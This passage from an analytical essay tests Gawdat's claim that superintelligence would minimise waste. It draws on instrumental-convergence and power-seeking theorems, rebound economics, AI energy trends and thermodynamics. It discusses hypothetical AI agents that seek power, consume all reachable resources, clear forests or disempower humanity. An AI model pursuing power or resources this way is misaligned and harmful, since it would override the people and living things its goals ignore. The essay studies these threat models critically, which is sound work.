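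The case for efficiency also assumes that agents care mainly about results. In Gallow's setup, Sia can care about every detail of history, including how she does things. Doing a job with less energy is then a different outcome from doing it with more, and random desires favor the wasteful method as often as the thrifty one. Efficiency is useful to the chess program and most of the systems that people have a reason to build because their goals are mainly about results, but intelligence alone doesn't make it useful to an agent.

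### When does power predict behavior?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also uses random goals, but these goals are about final outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that an agent's preferences about different outcomes are independent. On the simplest definition he considers, an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones.

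An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If its options expand in every direction, it will almost certainly do so. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can come close to expanding an agent's options in this way.

Gallow thinks results of this kind are too easy to get, because having anything, even birthday candles, can't hurt an agent that gives up nothing to have it. Tarsney replies that the results do show something more, because an agent that strictly gains from a position will give something up, or run some risk, to reach it.

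The larger problem is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of ½, with ⅙ for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless gets ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. The two agents would choose different positions, so ranking the positions by power can't predict both choices. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents choose without further information about their goals.

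The theory that agents with different goals will all seek power predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of becoming able to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Few goals would give it a reason to refuse that power, unless trying to get it meant giving up a lot or the alternative was already excellent. The theory predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where grabbing power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

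Many efficiency improvements avoid this problem. If an agent uses 10 units of energy on an improvement that saves 50, it ends up with 40 more units for any purpose, and it gives up nothing if it can wait for the savings. The problem returns when an improvement uses one resource to save another. Whether a large saving in energy is worth a week's delay depends on what the agent wants and how soon it wants it.

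### From useful to catastrophic

A thing can be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis runs together two claims and that arguments for an AI catastrophe need a third:

- Goal realization: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
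- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

Thorstad has several objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to support catastrophic goal pursuit. The theorem defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could seek that for a harmless goal such as saving whales. The result also depends on how finely the modeler divides up the outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favor going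 to Dreamland and staying there. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But if the agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behavior.

Shuffling an agent's values also doesn't show what values it could easily have had. Suppose Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but upbringing and moral learning made Thorstad's actual values far more likely than the swapped ones. Training could likewise make some values far more likely than others in an AI.

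Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this last objection. They note that designers try to specify good rewards and that some shuffles are more likely than others in practice, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The argument then depends on the quality of training rather than on mathematics, which is probably the right basis for it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an agent that cares somewhat is a better reply to the bank example. Thorstad's scruples hold because they outweigh the money. An AI with weaker scruples and a much larger prize might act differently, at least if it maximizes utility and can take the prize by force. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that even a modest concern for others could be enough. A state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it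 may care somewhat about the welfare of their people. Which side is right depends on how strong the concern is and how much there is to gain, and no theorem supplies those numbers. Tarsney adds that defenders don't need a high probability, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be alarming enough.

The same distinctions apply to efficiency, and they create a problem for Gawdat. It is easy to show that saving resources would help with most goals, and fairly plausible that capable agents would try to save them. But Gawdat's argument works only if the wish to save overrides the goal that the savings are for, and an instrumental goal can't override the goal it serves.

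### The remainder

The argument that different goals lead to efficiency is simpler than the one for power. An agent that does the same thing with fewer resources has some left over, which helps if it has any use for them.

Suppose a new method saves *s* units of a resource each time the agent uses it, the agent will use it *n* times, and developing it costs *k* units of the same resource. If the agent would otherwise have had *r* units to spare, it now has *r* + *ns* − *k*. Let v(*r*) be the most utility it can get from *r* spare units. The gain is then

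v(r + ns − k) − v(r)

For example, a method that takes 30 units to develop and saves 2 units on each of 20 occasions leaves the agent with 10 more units than before. As long as the total saving, *ns*, is at least the development requirement, *k*, the gain can't be negative, because the agent can ignore any extra units. The gain is positive if the extra units make a better outcome possible.

An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that destroys them can both use methods that take fewer resources. This argument doesn't depend on counting outcomes or drawing goals at random. Acquiring resources also leaves an agent with more to use, but it may involve a long journey or a fight with whoever has them now. Saving starts with resources the agent already controls, so it avoids many of the drawbacks that make power-seeking hard to predict.

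The argument assumes that a method that uses fewer resources achieves the same thing, but it may not for an agent that values the activity itself. A cable car takes a hiker to the summit with less effort, but the hiker wanted to walk. The hiker might still welcome cheaper boots, which leave more money for other walks. Such agents therefore have a reason to economize on everything except the part they value.

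Other agents have no use for the remainder. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would only delay the milk, and any energy she saved would be worthless to her after the delivery. Some resources can't be stored, such as sunlight on a solar panel when the battery is full. An agent might also do better without a visible surplus if rivals would try to take it.

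Agents with limited goals probably have a use for spare resources more often than it seems. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. If nothing else has a higher expected utility, it never runs out of uses for more resources. This reasoning applies to agents that maximize expected utility, but not to a system that simply stops when it has done its job.

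The spare resources might also never be needed. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For example, an unused emergency reserve promotes a goal if promoting means making success more likely, but not if it means contributing to the result.

### The goals stay where they were

None of these results shows final goals becoming more alike. Benson-Tilsen and Soares fix the agent's utility function before it acts, and the agent keeps that function no matter what it takes from each region. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards and count how many arrangements favor each action, but they don't show that one set of rewards would change into another. Gallow's random desires are just as varied after Sia chooses as before.

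An agent can even have instrumental reasons to be kind. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, in a situation where promoting human welfare is the best way to calculate more of them. It would treat people well until it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying them. It would have reason to use energy efficiently both before and after that point, because wasted energy means fewer decimals.

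## Does greater efficiency mean using less and sparing more?

An agent that calculates decimals of pi wastes as little energy as it can, and still has a use for all the energy it can get. This is a problem for the second of the four claims, that self-improving systems consume or destroy less because they are more efficient. It follows from the definition of efficiency that

total resource use = amount obtained ÷ efficiency

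If efficiency doubles, total resource use halves only if the agent obtains no more than before.

### A thousand tonnes of steel

Suppose an AI system runs a paperclip factory with 1,000 tonnes of steel in the warehouse. Each clip takes one gram, so there is enough steel for a billion clips. The system then designs a clip that works just as well and takes half a gram.

The new design halves the steel needed per clip, whatever the AI's goal is. If the goal is to make 400 million clips, the AI uses 200 tonnes of steel instead of 400. If the goal is to make as many clips as possible, it uses all 1,000 tonnes with either design, but makes two billion clips instead of one billion.

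In Gawdat's example of thrift, Bartlett wants one company and would rather pay $200,000 for it than $1 million. Wasting less probably seems to lead naturally to consuming less because his goal is fixed at one company. A founder who wanted as many companies as possible would spend the whole $1 million on five.

A fixed target doesn't guarantee modest consumption either. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could keep checking them forever. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong with the clips, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check adds 0.0009 to expected utility, the second adds 0.00009, and every later check adds a smaller but still positive amount.

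Bostrom says this holds only if further checks carry no relevant penalty for the agent. If the utility function subtracted one millionth for each check, the agent would stop after three, because a fourth would add only 0.0000009. If a new method cut the resources needed for each check, and so the penalty, to a tenth, the agent would make four checks, but the total resources it used on them would fall by 87%. So a limited goal combined with even a tiny penalty for using resources gives the result that supporters of the hypothesis expect, provided the designers include that penalty.

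Even an agent with narrow concerns could use a great many resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond, to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet and defenses that keep it safe. Better technology makes this more attractive because it lets an agent do more with a given amount of matter and makes matter easier to collect. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching a single one could be enough to colonize a large part of the observable universe. Bostrom allows that an agent that lacks such technology, or arrives after others have claimed everything within reach, may find expansion not worth the resources it takes.

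### When cheaper means more

Most real demand lies between a fixed target and an unlimited one. When people can get more heat, light or transport from the same fuel, each unit of heat, light or transport costs them less, so they usually use more. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that the rebound could be larger than the saving, and that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

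Bartlett told Gawdat a version of this story while discussing jobs for software developers in The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), though he couldn't remember the effect's name. In his version, people feared that cheaper coal would ruin the coal industry, but they found so many new uses for trains that the industry boomed. The story is a good objection to Gawdat's later argument that intelligence minimizes waste, but neither of them brought it up again then.

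The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. Suppose energy is the whole cost of a service and efficiency increases by a factor *m*. The price falls to 1/*m* of what it was. If the elasticity is a constant, ε, people buy *m*^ε times as much, and each unit takes 1/*m* as much energy. Energy use therefore changes by a factor of

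m^ε × 1/m = m^(ε − 1)

When efficiency doubles, this gives:

| Elasticity | Amount of the service people buy | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times as much | 0.50 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an engineer who expected to save 50% of the energy would save only 29%. At an elasticity of 1.5, energy use would rise by 41%, as Jevons feared. The top row describes the factory with an order for 400 million clips, and the row for an elasticity of 1 describes the factory that makes as many clips as its steel allows.

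Jevons's result is far from universal. When energy is a small part of a service's cost, as it often is, greater efficiency barely lowers the price. If energy makes up a fifth of the cost, doubling efficiency cuts the price by only 10%. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, people would then buy about 17% more of the service, and total energy use would fall by about 41%.

### AI's own electricity use

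Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip can do about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100. AI's total power consumption is still rising because companies are installing new chips faster than efficiency is improving.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If every chip in use had become 40% more efficient over that year, the power needed to run them all would still have grown about 1.9 times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows a similar pattern at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months (about 3.3 times a year), and the record for power capacity doubles every ten (about 2.3 times a year). These rates imply an efficiency gain of about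 43% a year, close to the 40% assumed for chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the estimate for its successor, Colossus 2, to 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, where about one in five power estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI calculates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. The calculation assumes that every chip runs at full power, but not all of them do.

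Some of this growth is probably not a rebound. Ostrovsky explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that running a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, but that developers build much larger models, which attract more customers. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Many of those people probably came because the models had improved, and would have come even if chips had become no more efficient.

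Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. For that alone to explain a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity, the elasticity would have to be about 2.4, which is very high. Cheaper computing has surely contributed to the growth, partly by making larger models affordable, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The history of computing also favors the hypothesis. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton recalls that during the 2010s companies moved their work from their own inefficient data centers to modern shared ones. Digital services grew a lot, while electricity demand rose far more slowly. Mytton thinks AI can't repeat this, because the major labs already use efficient facilities. AI's electricity use also remains modest in absolute terms. Ostrovsky puts it at a few percent of US consumption, less than lighting or air conditioning,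 and notes that AI might save energy elsewhere by improving heating, cooling and the grid.

People made all of these decisions, so the figures aren't evidence of what an AI would want. They do show that years of rapid efficiency gains don't limit consumption when whoever controls the resources has a use for more. A self-improving system with an open-ended goal would have a use for more, as the companies did.

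### Waste for whom?

What a superintelligence would count as waste depends on its goals, so it might want more and more computation even though Gawdat could answer that most of it would be wasteful. A timber company would see a fallen tree left to rot as waste, while a conservationist would say that hauling it away is the waste, because beetles live in it and woodpeckers eat the beetles. They disagree about what the forest is for, and greater efficiency wouldn't settle that.

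Omohundro expects self-improving systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards expected utility. An agent that only wanted paperclips would treat a forest as waste, because the trees take up land and sunlight that a factory could use, and their roots may cover iron ore. If the agent were careful to avoid waste, it would therefore clear the forest.

This applies to people as well as trees. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry in an online forum's encyclopedia, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that an AI need neither love nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The entry also allows that an AI might value people for their own sake, in which case it wouldn't want to take them apart.

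Efficiency can endanger forests even when an AI was meant to value them. According to the same entry, the efficiency drive will lead an AI to replace physical events with computer simulations as far as it can, since simulations take fewer resources. If developers tell a system to keep forests thriving, but its utility function scores a detailed simulated forest as highly as a real one, the system would have a reason to simulate the forest and clear the land. A less efficient system with the same faulty goal might never find this shortcut.

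Bartlett immediately saw the difficulty with Gawdat's argument about waste and asked whether an AI designed for efficiency would object to people making demands on health and social services. Gawdat agreed that it definitely would, and added that it wouldn't let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California either.

A system could reduce the demand for health care by preventing disease, which nearly everyone would welcome, or by refusing to treat the very old. Refusing treatment could well take fewer resources, and a system that only disliked waste would have no reason to prefer prevention. Gawdat may have had prevention in mind, but then he is relying on concern for patients to rule out refusing treatment.

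Bartlett next objected that an AI wouldn't want him to have children, because they would be an inefficiency too. Gawdat replied that this follows only if life is an inefficiency. He said people see life as a problem of scarcity, in which more children take more. In his account, nature just needs more deer to thrive and doesn't have to kill the tigers. The tigers eat the weakest deer, the tigers' droppings feed the trees, and the deer eat the leaves. Gawdat concluded that the clever way to create abundance is to have more life.

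The idea that a more efficient system would spare more has some merit. A planner who counted only what children consume would miss that they grow up and may produce more than they consumed. In an ecosystem, one animal's droppings are another organism's food, so removing a species that looks useless can do damage far away. A more intelligent system would be less likely to make either mistake.

But Gawdat's summary, that "the smarter way of propagating life is to have more life", only applies to someone who already wants to propagate life. It gives an AI running a paperclip factory no reason to keep deer alive. The abundance is also limited, because leaves need sunlight and little grows under a field of solar panels. The weakest deer get eaten, so the example offers little reassurance to someone asking about health services. The economic case for children depends on people's work being worth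 something, and earlier in the interview Gawdat had challenged Bartlett to name one job that an AI or a robot couldn't do.

### When is it worth sparing a forest?

A better defense of the hypothesis can leave nature's wisdom out of it. Destroying things takes effort. A living forest also does useful work, such as filtering water, and contains information that nobody has read yet, in the genes and chemistry of its species. An agent that doesn't care about the forest at all could still have good reasons to leave it alone. It would do so if

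C + S + I + W > G

- G is what the forest's resources would add to the agent's goal.
- C is the cost of taking them, including any fight with whoever defends the forest.
- S is the value to the agent of the services it would lose.
- I is the value of the information it would lose.
- W is the value it gives to the forest for its own sake, which may be zero.

Suppose the ore under the forest would yield 1,000 tonnes of steel. At one gram per clip, G is 1,000 million clips. Suppose also that clearing and mining would use resources that could otherwise make 300 million clips, and replacing the water supply would use another 200 million clips' worth. The agent thinks it might learn something about materials from the unstudied species, and values that chance at 600 million clips. With W at zero, the left side is 1,100 million, which is more than G, so an agent that wants only paperclips spares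 the forest.

The deciding reason to spare the forest here is the information it contains. Information is valuable when it might lead to better decisions. Bostrom gives the standard account, in which its value is the difference between what the best decisions would achieve with it and without it. An agent that doesn't yet know what it could learn from a forest also has a reason to wait, because it can cut the trees down later but can't bring back an extinct beetle.

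The protection lasts only while the agent can't get the same information with fewer resources. If it can sample and sequence every species for the equivalent of 50 million clips, the left side drops to 550 million and the agent clears the forest. Bostrom's account also implies that information has no value if it could never change the agent's decisions, so a paperclip maker that already understood materials perfectly would gain nothing by studying beetles.

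Now suppose the agent does care about the forest, and W is 700 million. Even after it has copied the information, the left side is 1,250 million and G is only 1,000 million, so it leaves the forest alone. Then it designs the half-gram clip. The same ore would now make 2,000 million clips, and if the other figures stay the same, the agent clears the forest. It values the forest as much as before, but because it uses ore more efficiently, sparing the forest would now mean giving up twice as many clips.

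A more capable system would often need fewer resources to mine, clean water and copy genomes, so C, S and I would tend to shrink. G could grow, as it does with the lighter clip. If this is right, self-improvement would gradually remove the indirect reasons for sparing a forest and leave only W. The trend isn't certain, since ecosystems may be harder to replace or copy than they look. An agent that clears a forest before finding this out could lose a lot, so a careful one would keep some forests as insurance, though perhaps not many.

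G can shrink too. For a factory that already has 1,000 tonnes of steel and needs to make exactly a billion clips, the ore is worth almost nothing, and the effort of digging it up is reason enough not to clear the forest. This is the most favorable case for Gawdat. Efficiency helps here, because half-gram clips let the factory fill the order with 500 tonnes and make it even less likely to run short. An agent with a goal like this leaves most of the world alone, as long as it doesn't use unlimited resources to make sure it has succeeded.

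Goals don't have to be completely satisfiable for this to work. Suppose an agent divides land between factories and forest, gives forest a tenth of the weight, and has diminishing returns from both. If *x* is the share of land for factories, its utility might be

U = √x + 0.1√(1 − x)

The resource balance principle implies that the best division leaves about 1% of the land as forest. Without diminishing returns, the utility would be x + 0.1(1 − x), where x is the share of land used for factories. Every hectare would be worth ten times as much as a factory site as it would be as forest, so the agent would leave no forest at all. A slight concern for other life can therefore protect some of it, but only if the agent gains less from each additional unit of everything else as it gets more.

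Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. An agent that could collect the rest and set aside 1% of it for living things would give them about twenty million times what Earth now receives. It could leave the whole planet alone with almost no loss to its other goals. This is probably a better argument from abundance than the one about tigers, but it works only if the agent cares about life at least slightly, and counts real life rather than a substitute that takes fewer resources.

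This also depends on the agent being able to work in space. Until it can, nearly all the resources it can reach are on Earth. Forests now cover almost a third of Earth's land, so keeping only 1% of the land as forest would be a catastrophe. An agent that expected to have the Sun's energy later could hold back from using Earth's resources in the meantime, but that would delay its factories. Its willingness to wait would depend on how much it cares about results far in the future.

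## Does physics push intelligence towards using little energy?

Gawdat's argument borrows the name of a real principle in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, but that principle has nothing to do with using little energy. The argument suggests something like a physical law favoring low energy use, because it uses this name and starts from entropy. If there were such a law, a superintelligence might use little energy whatever it cared about.

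### The minimum energy principle

According to the minimum energy principle, a closed system held at constant entropy and volume settles at its lowest possible internal energy. "Closed" here means the system can exchange energy with its surroundings but not matter. Suppose someone lowers a marble to the bottom of a bowl so slowly that nothing heats up. The energy the marble loses goes into the hand that lowers it, and the marble ends up with the least energy it can have in that bowl. If someone drops the marble instead, friction turns the lost energy into heat, and the marble and bowl together have as much energy as before.

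The principle describes where a system ends up, and it would hold even in a universe without agents. A person who wants the marble on a high shelf can put it there without breaking any law of physics.

The minimum energy principle also concerns the energy a system contains, not the energy it uses. A full reservoir behind a dam contains a lot of energy but uses none. An agent that keeps the reservoir full for a dry year is being thrifty, but it is also keeping the water well above its minimum energy. A data center at equilibrium with its surroundings would be switched off and as warm as the air outside, so a superintelligence that followed the principle would stop working.

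### Where the disorder goes

The entropy of an object measures how many ways its particles could be arranged without any visible difference. If there are *W* equally likely arrangements, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Kelvins count temperature from absolute zero, so 300 K is a warm room.) By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, apart from tiny fluctuations.

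Entropy limits how much of an object's energy can do anything useful. At a constant temperature *T*, the free energy of an object with internal energy *U* is

F = U − TS

and the drop in *F* during a process is the most work anyone can get out of it. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship at the same temperature as the sea can't run its engines on it.

The second law allows entropy to fall in one place if it rises at least as much somewhere else. Suppose a freezer at 250 K stands in a kitchen at 300 K. Taking 1,000 joules of heat out of the food lowers the food's entropy by 1,000/250, or 4 joules per kelvin. The kitchen's entropy has to rise by at least 4 joules per kelvin, which takes at least 4 × 300 = 1,200 joules of heat. The extra 200 joules come from the electricity supply. A badly designed freezer might need 500 joules, which engineers could reduce a lot, but no freezer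 can do the job with fewer than 200.

Gawdat is right that intelligence can bring order to a place, but it can only do so by sending at least as much disorder elsewhere. Better technology reduces the disorder produced beyond that minimum. Freezing twice as much food still doubles the minimum heat an agent must release, and physics doesn't determine how much food it wants to freeze. Thermodynamics also gives an energy-saving agent no reason to prefer living things, since a forest, unlike bare rock, needs a constant supply of free energy.

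### What a computation has to use

For an AI, the most relevant limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K this limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why the limit exists. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, so the entropy of the data falls by k ln 2. The entropy of something else, usually the surrounding air, has to rise by at least that much.

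*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) estimates that conventional computers typically use about 100 million times as much energy as this limit, for reasons of speed and reliability. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for leading AI chips, closing that gap would take about 55 years. A self-improving system could therefore gain a lot by redesigning its hardware, which supports Omohundro's claim of an efficiency drive.

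But Landauer's bound is a minimum for each erased bit, and there is no maximum on how many bits a system erases. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, turns the bound into a minimum for intelligence itself. Perrier scores a system's intelligence, *I*, by how well it does on a set of weighted tasks, and assumes that each irreversible operation can contribute at most α to the score. The power needed over a time τ is then

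P ≥ (kT ln 2 / ατ) × I

A system that scores twice as high needs at least twice the power, unless it gets more out of each operation, runs colder or takes longer. Perrier acknowledges that the assumption that intelligence depends on irreversible operations is debatable. If it holds, physics sets a minimum power that rises with intelligence. The formula is the same whether the tasks are curing diseases or planning wars.

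### Thinking slowly

A computer can avoid much of Landauer's minimum by not erasing anything. An AND gate, a basic part of a processor, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give a 0, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in. A reversible computer uses only steps that it could run backwards. It can store every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the program in reverse, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Bennett notes that any deterministic computation can work this way if it keeps a copy of its input.

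The heat from each step of such a machine approaches zero only as its speed does. Something has to push the computation forward, and pushing faster creates more friction. Erasure has a similar penalty for speed, which Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out for a bit stored in the position of a jiggling particle. The least work needed to erase the bit in a time τ is

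W = kT (ln 2 + a/τ)

where *a* lies between ½ and 2 if the unit of time is roughly how long the particle takes to wander across the device. Erasing the bit over ten units of time takes at most 1.3 times Landauer's minimum. Erasing it in a tenth of a unit takes at least 8 times the minimum. *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reports an experiment that reached the finite-speed minimum to within its margin of error, and found that accuracy is part of the trade too.

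Slower isn't always thriftier in real hardware. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat rose with the time taken. One possible reason is leakage, since ordinary circuits lose some energy for as long as they are on. If switching wastes *a*/*t* and leakage wastes *bt* when each step takes a time *t*, the total is lowest at

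t = √(a/b)

and going any slower wastes energy. To double the best possible efficiency without changing *a*, engineers would have to cut the leakage rate to a quarter and make each step take twice as long. This matches the rule in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) that raising a circuit's peak efficiency *N* times makes its steps *N* times slower, at least for one broad family of designs.

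A very large computer can run faster overall if it uses less energy per step, because it has to get rid of its heat through its surface. Earley shows that once a conventional computer is big enough for heat to limit its speed, its total speed grows with its surface area, *A*. A reversible computer produces less heat per step, so it can use more of its interior, and its speed can grow with √(AV), where *V* is its volume. If a spherical computer becomes ten times as wide, a conventional design becomes 100 times as fast and a reversible one about 316 times as fast.

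An agent that wants results quickly would therefore have a reason to build reversible computers even if energy were free. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) makes the related point that components which give off less heat can sit closer together, so signals between them arrive sooner. But the reversible computer doesn't use less energy in total. At full speed, both enlarged computers use about 100 times as much power as before, because their larger surfaces can carry away about 100 times as much heat. With that power, the reversible one does about three times as much computation as the irreversible one.

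### When speed beats thrift

Engines show the conflict between speed and thrift more clearly. The best possible efficiency of an engine that takes heat from a source at temperature T_h and releases waste heat at T_c is

1 − T_c/T_h

With a boiler at 600 K and surroundings at 300 K, the maximum possible efficiency is 50%, but no engine can reach it while producing useful power. Heat flows into the engine only if the gas inside is colder than the boiler, and the smaller the temperature difference, the slower the flow. At exactly 50% efficiency there is no difference, so the engine delivers no power.

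In 1975 the physicists Curzon and Ahlborn asked how efficient such an engine is when it delivers as much power as it can. They assumed that its only losses come from heat flowing in and out at a limited rate, and found an efficiency of

1 − √(T_c/T_h)

which is about 29% for the same two temperatures. If heat flows equally easily on both sides, the power at any efficiency η is proportional to η × (T_h − T_c/(1 − η)). This gives:

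| Efficiency | Power, as a share of the maximum | Heat used per joule of work |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 100% | 3.4 joules |
| 40% | 78% | 2.5 |
| 45% | 48% | 2.2 |
| 49% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0 |

An agent trying to stop a flood with plenty of fuel and one engine should run the engine at 29% efficiency, but an agent with a fixed tank of fuel and no deadline should run it at close to 50%. The first agent could also buy a second engine and run both at 45%, which would give 95% of the power of one engine at 29% and burn 38% less fuel. Saving fuel this way takes more machinery instead of more time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which is scarcer.

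Some scientists argue that nature generally favors power over efficiency. In 1922, the American mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things, as long as there is unused energy for them to capture. In 1955, the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that natural systems tend to run at the efficiency that gives the most power. This claim became known as the maximum power principle.

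A falling weight that pulls up a lighter one illustrates the idea. If drag keeps the speed proportional to the difference between the weights, a 10-kilogram weight lifting 9 kilograms passes on 90% of its energy but moves slowly, delivering 9 × 1 = 9 units of power. When it lifts 5 kilograms, it passes on only 50% of its energy but delivers 5 × 5 = 25 units of power, the maximum for any load.

The principle is too uncertain to be strong evidence against Gawdat, though if it applied to intelligent machines, the successful ones would be powerful and rather wasteful. In a 1993 critique of Odum's theories, Månsson and McGlade argued that energy flow alone is too narrow a description of an ecosystem. Selection favors organisms that leave more offspring, and a cactus can do that by living slowly. Lotka himself expected organisms that use energy economically to have the advantage when its supply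 is limited. The principle also describes what survives, so it would not by itself give any particular machine a reason to use more power.

The same physics can support opposite conclusions. In their essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) start from entropy, as Gawdat does, and agree that war is a terrible waste. But they believe that living and other open systems naturally evolve to use up *more* energy, and that trying to stop the growth of intelligence would go against the nature of life.

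Zhu and Zhu also think AI could save much more energy than it uses, at least at first. For example, finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 or so large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tons of fuel. A ton of ship fuel contains about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so if these rough figures are right, the energy saved would be thousands of times the energy used. They expect an extreme rebound effect to reverse these savings if AI comes to run, without any limits, an economy several times the size of today's, and the heat could eventually exceed what Earth can safely release into space.

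The essay's curves are illustrations, not based on data. But it gives more weight to physical limits than Gawdat does, and it predicts that restraint will come from limits people deliberately impose.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A much better physical argument for patience is that the universe is getting colder and, by Landauer's bound, erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use this to suggest why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Advanced civilizations may have gathered their resources long ago and then gone to sleep until they can compute more with them. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

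The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K. As the universe expands, this radiation should cool for about another 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. On these figures, the energy in Earth's mass would eventually support more computation than the energy in all the mass of the observable universe would today. Without this floor, waiting would always bring a further gain, and the civilization would never have a reason to wake up.

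Sandberg and colleagues also give a reason for a civilization to use energy slowly after waking. A civilization heats itself up when it computes, and the total number of bits it can erase with a fixed supply of energy is inversely proportional to P^(1/4), where *P* is the power it uses. If it uses its energy 10,000 times more slowly, it can erase ten times as many bits.

The full gain of 10³⁰ is probably out of reach, because below about 10⁻⁸ K errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling wouldn't prevent. A civilization that woke up at that point, in about 270 billion years, could erase around 300 million times as many bits per joule as it could today. Waiting would still bring a very large benefit to an agent that cared about results so far ahead.

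Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is currently no such reward for waiting. They object to the argument's unstated assumption that a civilization has to send all its unwanted entropy into the background radiation. If it did, the radiation's temperature would matter a great deal.

But the universe today is full of things that could absorb entropy instead, such as hot and cold objects that have not yet reached the same temperature. The resource that matters is the gap between the entropy these objects have and the most they could have, which physicists call negentropy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of data, whatever the temperature of space. For example, an ideal engine running between a hot rock and a cold rock can power the erasure and put the entropy into the cold rock. The civilization uses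 up some of the rocks' negentropy, but it would use just as much if it erased the same data a trillion years later.

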